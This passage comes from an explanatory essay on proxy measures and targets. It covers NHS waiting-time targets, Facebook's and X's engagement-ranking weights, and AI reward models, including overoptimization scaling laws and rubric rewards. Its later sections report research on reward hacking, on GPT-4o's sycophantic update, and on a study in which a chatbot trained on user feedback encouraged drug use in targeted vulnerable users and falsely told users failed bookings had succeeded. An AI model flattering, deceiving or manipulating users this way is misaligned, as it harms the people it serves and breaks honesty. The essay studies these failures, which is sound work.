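In the better-known version, set in Delhi, the British offer a bounty for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to collect it. When the government cancels the bounty, the breeders release their snakes. The economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), but nobody seems to have traced it to a record from the time.

The story of the Soviet nail factory is no better documented. In the usual telling, planners set a target for the number of nails and got millions of tiny ones, then set a target by weight and got a few gigantic ones. Its best-known source is a cartoon in the satirical magazine Krokodil, in which a factory fulfils its monthly plan with a single huge nail. The joke did have a basis. Alec Nove, an economist who specialised in the Soviet Union, wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and that paper was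 too thick when planners set its target in tons.

### When targets work

From 2001 the government published star ratings of hospitals and ambulance services in the English National Health Service, based largely on waiting times. Managers who missed the main targets could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from auditors and parliamentary inquiries. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to come in under the limit. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and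 cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waits.

Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

None of this shows whether patients as a whole waited less. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues used a natural experiment to find out. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service and a growing budget but didn't adopt England's published ratings and threats to managers' jobs. Waiting times for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. They also looked for the damage one would expect, and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

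The four-hour target for emergency departments also seems to have done more good than harm. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) tested for several of the distortions that critics had predicted and found no evidence of them. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, did find some distortion, with doctors admitting more patients to hospital as the deadline approached. But affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and 14 per cent fewer of them died within 30 days.

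These results refute the claims that a target always ruins the measure and that gaming always outweighs the improvement. They are still compatible with the Bristol case, because an average can improve while some patients lose their sight as a result, and a study of the average may not detect that harm.

The waiting-time targets probably worked because a shorter wait is a formative indicator, meaning it is part of what patients want, while a reading score is only a sign of how well pupils read. But targets based on formative indicators can still fail. Smaller classes are also worth having, yet Columbia could report them without creating them. A few English hospitals did falsify waiting times, but patients knew how long they had waited and auditors checked the records.

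It also matters who decides which cases count. Bypass surgeons could leave a difficult patient out of their figures by not operating, while an emergency department has much less control over which patients arrive.

### When people start to care about the measure

Everyone described so far could have known the difference between the score and the goal. A Wells Fargo employee who opened an account in a customer's name didn't believe he had deepened the bank's relationship with that customer. But people working honestly can lose sight of the difference.

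The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call it *surrogation* when managers come to act as though a measure were the strategy it stands for. A company that wants satisfied customers may survey them, and after a while its managers think about survey scores when they mean to think about customers. The term doesn't cover a manager who knows that the survey is a poor guide and chases high scores for her bonus.

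In *Lost in Translation* (2012), the three researchers ran experiments in which participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy, using imperfect measures of its success. Paying participants according to a single measure made them more likely to treat that measure as the strategy itself. Paying them according to several measures of the same strategy reduced the effect, presumably because several numbers are harder to mistake for one goal. In a second paper (2013), participants were less likely to confuse measure and strategy if they had helped choose the strategy.

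These exercises show that surrogation can begin quickly and that the way an employer uses a measure affects it. But they were short and used invented companies, so they can't show how strong surrogation is after ten years in a job, when a manager has had more time to learn what the numbers miss but also more time to get used to them.

Surrogation is mistaking the measure for the goal, but *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a deeper change, in the goal itself. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters an institution or uses a technology that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. That version then takes over the person's reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a student goes to university to understand something and leaves caring about grades.

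One of Nguyen's examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on law school rankings. Before the rankings, applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal education, since one school might be good for public service and another for corporate work. Once a magazine ranked the schools in a single list, many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, and so adopted the magazine's weights instead of deciding what mattered to them.

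One objection to Nguyen's argument is that people have always taken values from others, and that simple goals help. Someone who would never have exercised for "health" may walk five miles a day to reach a number. Nguyen accepts that clear measures can be useful and motivating, but he worries that institutions design them to work the same way for everyone, and so have to ignore whatever is particular to one person's life. A woman with a bad knee might be better off swimming, but a step counter won't record her swimming. She will notice the problem and stop using the counter if she still cares about health, but not if she has come to care about steps instead.

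Nguyen's argument is mostly philosophical, and he doesn't estimate how often this happens. It would also be hard to detect. In the other cases, someone could compare the score with a measure that nobody was trying to raise. For the kindness score, Ana's friends could provide one by saying which weeks she was kind. But if the friends have been keeping score too, they may come to think a kind week is one with plenty of compliments. Their verdicts would then agree with the formula and seem to prove that it worked.

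## How have weighted scoring formulas worked on social media?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts with a score much like the one for kindness. The score, which the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points for likes, comments and other responses between people. Most of the public evidence about it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. They include the weights, objections from Facebook's staff, and what the company found when it changed the formula.

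### Points for meaningful interactions

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research that interacting with people was better for users than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the change also had a less publicised purpose, which was to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

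The team had just over a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP was worth 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it contained about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

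Some evidence supported the weights. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive, and found that who responded mattered more to them than how they responded. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of response kept people posting, which is closer to the company's second purpose than to its first.

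The points didn't depend on what a comment said. Suppose friends' responses count in full. A photo of a new baby that gets 40 likes from friends would earn 40 points, while a post that gets a long insult from each of five strangers would earn 45 (5 × 30 × 0.3).

The change succeeded at first by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

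That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the score rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed article, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

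Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively may want to blame an algorithm, but they are consistent with what one would expect from the points.

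### The weight on anger

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016, including "love", "sad" and "angry", and from 2017 it counted each as five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so shows a stronger response. In public, the company said it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes".

According to Nieman Lab (2021), a staff member asked at the time, "to play devil's advocate", whether the new weight would fill feeds with controversial posts rather than agreeable ones. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes a warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, to which a colleague replied, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once publicly told a user that the angry reaction was a way to show dislike. Because the reaction had a positive weight, people who used it to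 ask for less of something got more of it.

In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook changed the weight in stages:

| Period | "Angry", in likes | Other reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
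| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love" and "sad" |

Staff proposed changes during the long gap between the second and third rows of the table. In July 2019 they suggested cutting several reactions to the value of a like or to nothing, and a later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. A staffer wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. Equal weights treated an angry reaction as evidence that other people would want to see the post, although they may have looked neutral.

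Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and in 2020 the company relented and set the reaction's weight to zero. The choice of zero was also partly about public relations. A July 2020 document records that the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and according to one internal document, their activity on the site didn't change. Facebook altered other parts of the formula at about the same time, so the new weight may not account for all of the improvement. For example, Facebook stopped counting comments that consisted of a single full stop, which had each counted as 15 likes and which people had used to push posts up the feed.

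Some weights had little to do with what users valued. Facebook tended to set very high weights for new features it wanted people to adopt, and a live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts. According to one internal document, this led to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60.

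A data scientist discovered in 2019 that the scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook could demote a post it considered harmful by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million after one halving and would need 21 halvings to fall below 500.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had always counted likes, comments and shares. The spokesperson also said the company had tested three versions before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which is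 why Facebook has a team to track them down.

Some journalists thought the coverage of the angry reaction was unfair. Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight and that people used it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. People also gave 63 billion likes a week. At five points per reaction, the angry reaction would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three responses.

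That average is good evidence that anger wasn't the main source of points on Facebook, but it doesn't show which posts got the angry reactions. A political post with 100 likes and 60 angry reactions would have scored 400 points, 300 of them from the angry reactions. The data scientists had found the problem on posts about politics and health. Angry comments also earned points, and one of five words was worth as much as six angry reactions.

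Stone's argument is harder to test, because the same elections can't be rerun without MSI. One measure found that insults on Spanish political pages rose 43 per cent, but it covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, which may have contributed to the rise. Even so, Facebook could have done more about the effects it had found. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting health and civic posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, because tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg said the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

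### The formulas of Twitter and X

Outsiders know Facebook's weights only from leaks, but Twitter published some of its own in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. For each post, a model predicted how likely the viewer was to take each of several actions. The ranking score was a weighted sum of those predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

In NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm?*, former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen calculates that Twitter's formula valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to at 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists penalties of −74 for negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", and −369 for a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's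 *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the high weight on negative feedback is good because it lets people improve their own feeds by spending a little time marking what they don't want.

Twitter, by then called X, released new code on 20 January 2026 and a major update on 15 May. The prediction model now used the same architecture as Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, and X claimed to have removed every hand-engineered feature. The system still combined its predictions in a weighted sum, with positive weights on actions such as likes and replies and negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. X hadn't published the values of these weights, which the May code loads as parameters when it runs, as nisalrenuja (2026) explains in *X For You Feed Algorithm*. Readers could therefore see which actions counted against a post but not by how much.

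X published the values of its weights in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, the model makes about 60 predictions for each post. The walk-through lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gives the same figures for replies and copied links.

The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Many people missed this and divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight on reports has to be large partly because reports are so rare. Suppose the model predicts a 5 per cent chance that a viewer will like a post, a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance that the viewer will copy the link. These add 0.025,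 0.025 and 0.02 points, or 0.07 in total. A 0.03 per cent chance of a report subtracts about 0.07 points, which cancels that total.

### When people report in concert

People may report a post because it breaks the rules, or because they dislike the author and want fewer people to see his posts. If many readers who don't know each other report the same post, they quite likely did so because it breaks the rules. But if a group has agreed to report everything a journalist writes, the number of reports mostly measures how large and determined the group is. A fixed penalty for each report would let such a group decide what strangers see.

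X's formula gives some protection against this, because the penalty depends on the viewer. Suppose 1,000 campaigners report every post by the journalist. If the model learns only that these 1,000 people tend to report her, her posts will sink only in their feeds. But the model also makes predictions for people who have never seen her work, based on the behaviour of similar users. If it can't distinguish the campaigners from ordinary readers with the same interests, it may also raise the predicted chance that those readers will report her. The increase needn't be large, since in the example above a rise of three in 10,000 cancelled out the post's entire positive score.

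Whether this happens depends on how the trained model responds to a campaign, which nobody can work out from the weights. Reports may also feed into moderation and safety systems outside the formula, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* does not claim that coordinated reporting has no effect.

### What users say they want

A platform can check its formula by asking people what they think of the posts it selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They compared the posts the algorithm chose with the most recent posts from accounts the same users followed. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

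Twitter's algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. Milli and her co-authors then examined what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead. Anger, partisanship and hostility fell, but people might also have seen more posts they already agreed with. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and someone who cares about an informed public might not want to maximise them.

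An August 2026 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences found a similar mismatch on X. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 users about their personal values and compared the feed X's algorithm selected with the feed of accounts each person had chosen to follow. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People engage more with posts they disagree with, and the formula counts even an outraged reply as a sign of interest.

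X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the diagnosis but said it was out of date. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X had since given them a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The change in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes replies count four times as much. Bier claimed that ragebait had dropped roughly tenfold, but he was describing his own company's product, and Engadget's reporter hadn't noticed such a drop in their own feed.

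*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes another experiment, in which people configured a feed around values they chose and a language model labeled how strongly each post expressed them. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with their order when ranked by engagement. The chosen values also became more prominent in the new feeds, but this is weaker evidence of success because the researchers also used a language model's labels to measure prominence.

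### Choosing weights by faithfulness and noise

Platforms mostly choose their weights through experiments, surveys and judgement. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) ask what the best weights would be. In their model, two producers each offer a user one item, one more valuable to her than the other. The platform predicts how likely she is to click, like or otherwise engage with each item, and puts the item with the higher weighted sum of these predictions first. The best weights are those most likely to put the more valuable item first.

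Two properties of each behaviour matter for this. Its *value-faithfulness*, f, is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Its variance, s, is the size of the random error in the platform's predictions, which tends to be larger for behaviours with little past data. With two behaviours and independent, normally distributed errors, the chance of a correct ranking rises with:

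(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) / √(2 × (w₁²s₁ + w₂²s₂))

The top line is the better item's average lead, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of the error in that lead. Raising w₁ a little increases the lead in proportion to f₁ and the error variance in proportion to w₁s₁. At the best weights, both behaviours must add the same lead per unit of added variance, or the platform could gain by shifting weight from one to the other. So f₁/(w₁s₁) equals f₂/(w₂s₂), and each behaviour's weight should be proportional to f/s, its faithfulness divided by its variance.

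Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.02. The best weights are 0.4/0.1 = 4 for likes and 0.2/0.02 = 10 for clicks. Clicks get the larger weight even though they are only half as faithful to what the user values.

| Weights (likes : clicks) | Chance of ranking the better item first |
|---|---|
| Likes only | 81% |
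| Clicks only | 84% |
| 2 : 1, by faithfulness alone | 86% |
| 1 : 1 | 89% |
| 4 : 10, the best weights | 91% |

Equal weights come close to the best ones here, much as they did in Dawes's studies of prediction.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the rule on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They took the addresses with at least 100,000 views in each month of 2017 and ranked them using only the six reactions, including the like. They used the "love" reaction as a stand-in for value and set the faithfulness of every other reaction to its correlation with "love". They compared three sets of weights: Facebook's own, with one point for a like and five for every other reaction; weights based on faithfulness alone; and weights based on faithfulness divided by variance. They calculated the second and third sets from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's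 addresses.

Dividing by variance gave the highest total value. It also put less misinformation and better-quality websites at the top, according to fact-checkers' verdicts and expert ratings. These quality results are more convincing than the total value, because "love" defined the value that the weights were meant to raise, whereas nobody had used the fact-checks to set the weights. The best weights favoured "wow" as well as "love", which is a little surprising because Facebook's staff had found "wow" more often on toxic posts and misinformation. The test re-ranked old data, so no user saw the new rankings and no publisher could respond to them.

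The theory includes producers who try to raise their scores, for instance with clickbait titles. They put more effort into behaviours that have large weights and are easy to manipulate. In equilibrium, both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the best weights for the user stay the same. This result depends on manipulation being equally hard for both producers and leaving the value of what they produce unchanged. The Polish party that turned most of its posts negative changed what it produced. If attacks are also easier to write than policy posts, the worse producer may gain more from the competition for scores than the better one.

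The model also treats the sign of each signal as known and fixed. Milli, Pierson and Garg assume that every behaviour is more likely with the better item, and if one isn't, they count its opposite, such as not clicking. This doesn't help when a signal's direction depends on context, as it does with harsh words. A reply may be a friend's congratulations or a stranger's insult, and in Myanmar, according to a Facebook employee, a "haha" on a post that isn't a joke is an insult. X's extra weight for replies between people who follow each other separates some of the good replies from the bad, but an angry reply to a stranger still gets the usual weight of 5.

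## Can an AI model learn the value instead of being given a formula?

Facebook's staff had to decide that a comment was worth 30 points. AI developers often avoid such decisions by training a reward model on examples of what people prefer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses reward models because having people check every answer carefully costs too much. It describes the models' predictions as a proxy for harder questions, such as how helpful or accurate an answer is.

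### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a friend who gambles. The chatbot writes two answers, one praising the user's generosity and one warning against the loan, and people say which they prefer. The developer collects thousands of such comparisons and trains a reward model to give every answer a number, r, that fits people's choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

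chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If both answers get the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. If seven people in ten prefer the warning, the scores fit best when the warning's is about 0.85 higher. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

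With a reward model, nobody has to assign a fixed value to a harsh word. The model can score the same words highly in one conversation and poorly in another, so it can in principle handle both the needed warning and the apology after a quarrel, which no set of fixed weights could do. Even if nobody can codify kindness, a model might learn it from examples, as people do.

The developer then uses the reward model to improve the chatbot's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

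The reward model is still a proxy because it learns which answers people chose, and people may choose an answer that is bad for them. If most people prefer praise to a warning, it will score praise higher. It also learns from a limited set of answers, so its scores for other answers can be wrong, and selecting for high scores favours the answers it scores too high.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

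In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how much damage this does. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and called its scores "gold". They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

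The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To compare runs, they needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the language model from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their answers diverge. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

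best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

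The table shows the curve for best-of-n sampling if α is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing among 16 answers brings almost four fifths of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of the best-of-n curve from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10, the same as choosing among 60,000 answers, before the true objective began to fall.

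Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

If the smaller models' errors had been independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the earlier example of picking the top scorer from a group. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

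The experiment by Gao and colleagues leaves out any difference between the gold score and what people really want. Such a difference appeared in an earlier experiment, in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only seemed to hold the ball. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

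### What later experiments have changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the result. The newer experiments fit one closely:

gain in gold score ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

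where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The square root of K matches the early climb in the 2022 experiment. The part with log M is new, and Aouad and colleagues derive it from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they reveal nothing about any others. So the developer can at best find the best of those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 × log N) standard deviations above average.

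By this formula, the limit is about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so collecting 300 times as much data raises the limit by only a third. The formula also suggests how hard the developer should optimize. If K grows more slowly than log M, she wastes data, and if K grows faster, she risks overoptimization.

The derivation treats answers as unrelated, but a real reward model can use what it learned about one answer to score a similar one, which makes the close fit somewhat surprising. The gold scores again come from a model, so the fit doesn't establish how much people would gain.

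Evidence is mixed on how the size of the model being trained affects overoptimization. In the 2022 experiment, language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at nearly the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites later work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. It also cites experiments in which more capable systems exploited a badly specified reward more, ending with a higher proxy score and a lower true one. Greater capability seems to help when the reward is nearly right and hurt when it has a large flaw, but these comparisons are too few to establish this.

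Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found the same rise and fall with this method. Others use generative reward models, which write out a verdict, often with reasons, instead of just a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests these by using them to train other models, because a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers differs from how well a model trained with it turns out. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that an evaluator that reasons better isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

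The survey also reports that training a new reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but by less each time. This is consistent with the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning, which accounts for the shrinking benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight.

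### What users reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong with an update that made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

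Adding a signal can have this effect even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the developer adds the ratings at half weight, the frank answer gets 8 + 2 = 10 points and the flattering one gets 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, so training now favours flattery.

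The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

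OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But a simulation published six months earlier had shown that training for approval could produce much worse behaviour.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model in repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting. Within a few rounds it had learned several ways to win approval:

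- Users who described a wish to take drugs, steal or commit violence got encouragement.
- When a booking failed, which users couldn't see, the chatbot told them that it had succeeded.
- Users who asked political questions got strong agreement, however extreme their views.

Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers then made only a small share of the users in the therapy-like conversations do so. Even at 2 per cent, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

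Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

Language models played all the users. The researchers had asked for descriptions that implied the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to spot than real vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't typical, but they argue that a few users who rate this way may be enough for a model to learn to target them.

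### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the experiment closest to a kindness score in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and asked GPT-4o to make the chatbots' 3,667 answers warmer without changing their content or accuracy. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten answers, without using a reward model. The rewritten answers had more expressions of empathy, validation and words like "we".

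The models did become warmer, according to human raters and a measure based on language patterns. But they also made more mistakes on questions with clear answers.

| Type of question | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

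Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong.

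Over-optimizing a score doesn't explain this result, because the models learned by imitation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that people often write warmly when honesty would hurt, so a model trained on warm text may also learn to avoid hurtful truths. The developer wanted the model to show concern, as Ben does, but in effect trained it to flatter, as Ana does.

They don't claim that warmth always reduces accuracy. Training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might preserve both, though they haven't tested this. They say their results could overstate the risk if users rarely share personal details when asking factual questions. But their main tests used questions with definite answers, and they report early evidence that warm models agree with users too readily when giving personal advice.

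### Rubrics and the return of the weighted sum

Developers have recently gone back to writing down what they want, using rubrics, which are lists of criteria with positive or negative points. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, uses rubrics written by physicians to grade answers in 5,000 medical conversations. In rubric-based training, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the total points become the reward.

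Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula, which in words is:

reward = (points for good criteria met + points for bad criteria avoided) / (sum of all points, ignoring their signs)

Suppose a rubric for the question about the gambling friend gives +5 for acknowledging the user's worry, +3 for mentioning help for gamblers and −4 for advising the loan. An answer that avoids the penalty earns those 4 points, so the maximum is 12. An answer that does all three gets 8/12, or 0.67. A curt answer that only mentions the help gets (3 + 4)/12, or 0.58. Even an empty answer gets 4/12, or 0.33.

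The judge can apply criteria that a word count can't measure, such as whether an answer acknowledges someone's worry. But the reward still adds up separate points with fixed weights, so points for sympathy can offset dangerous advice.

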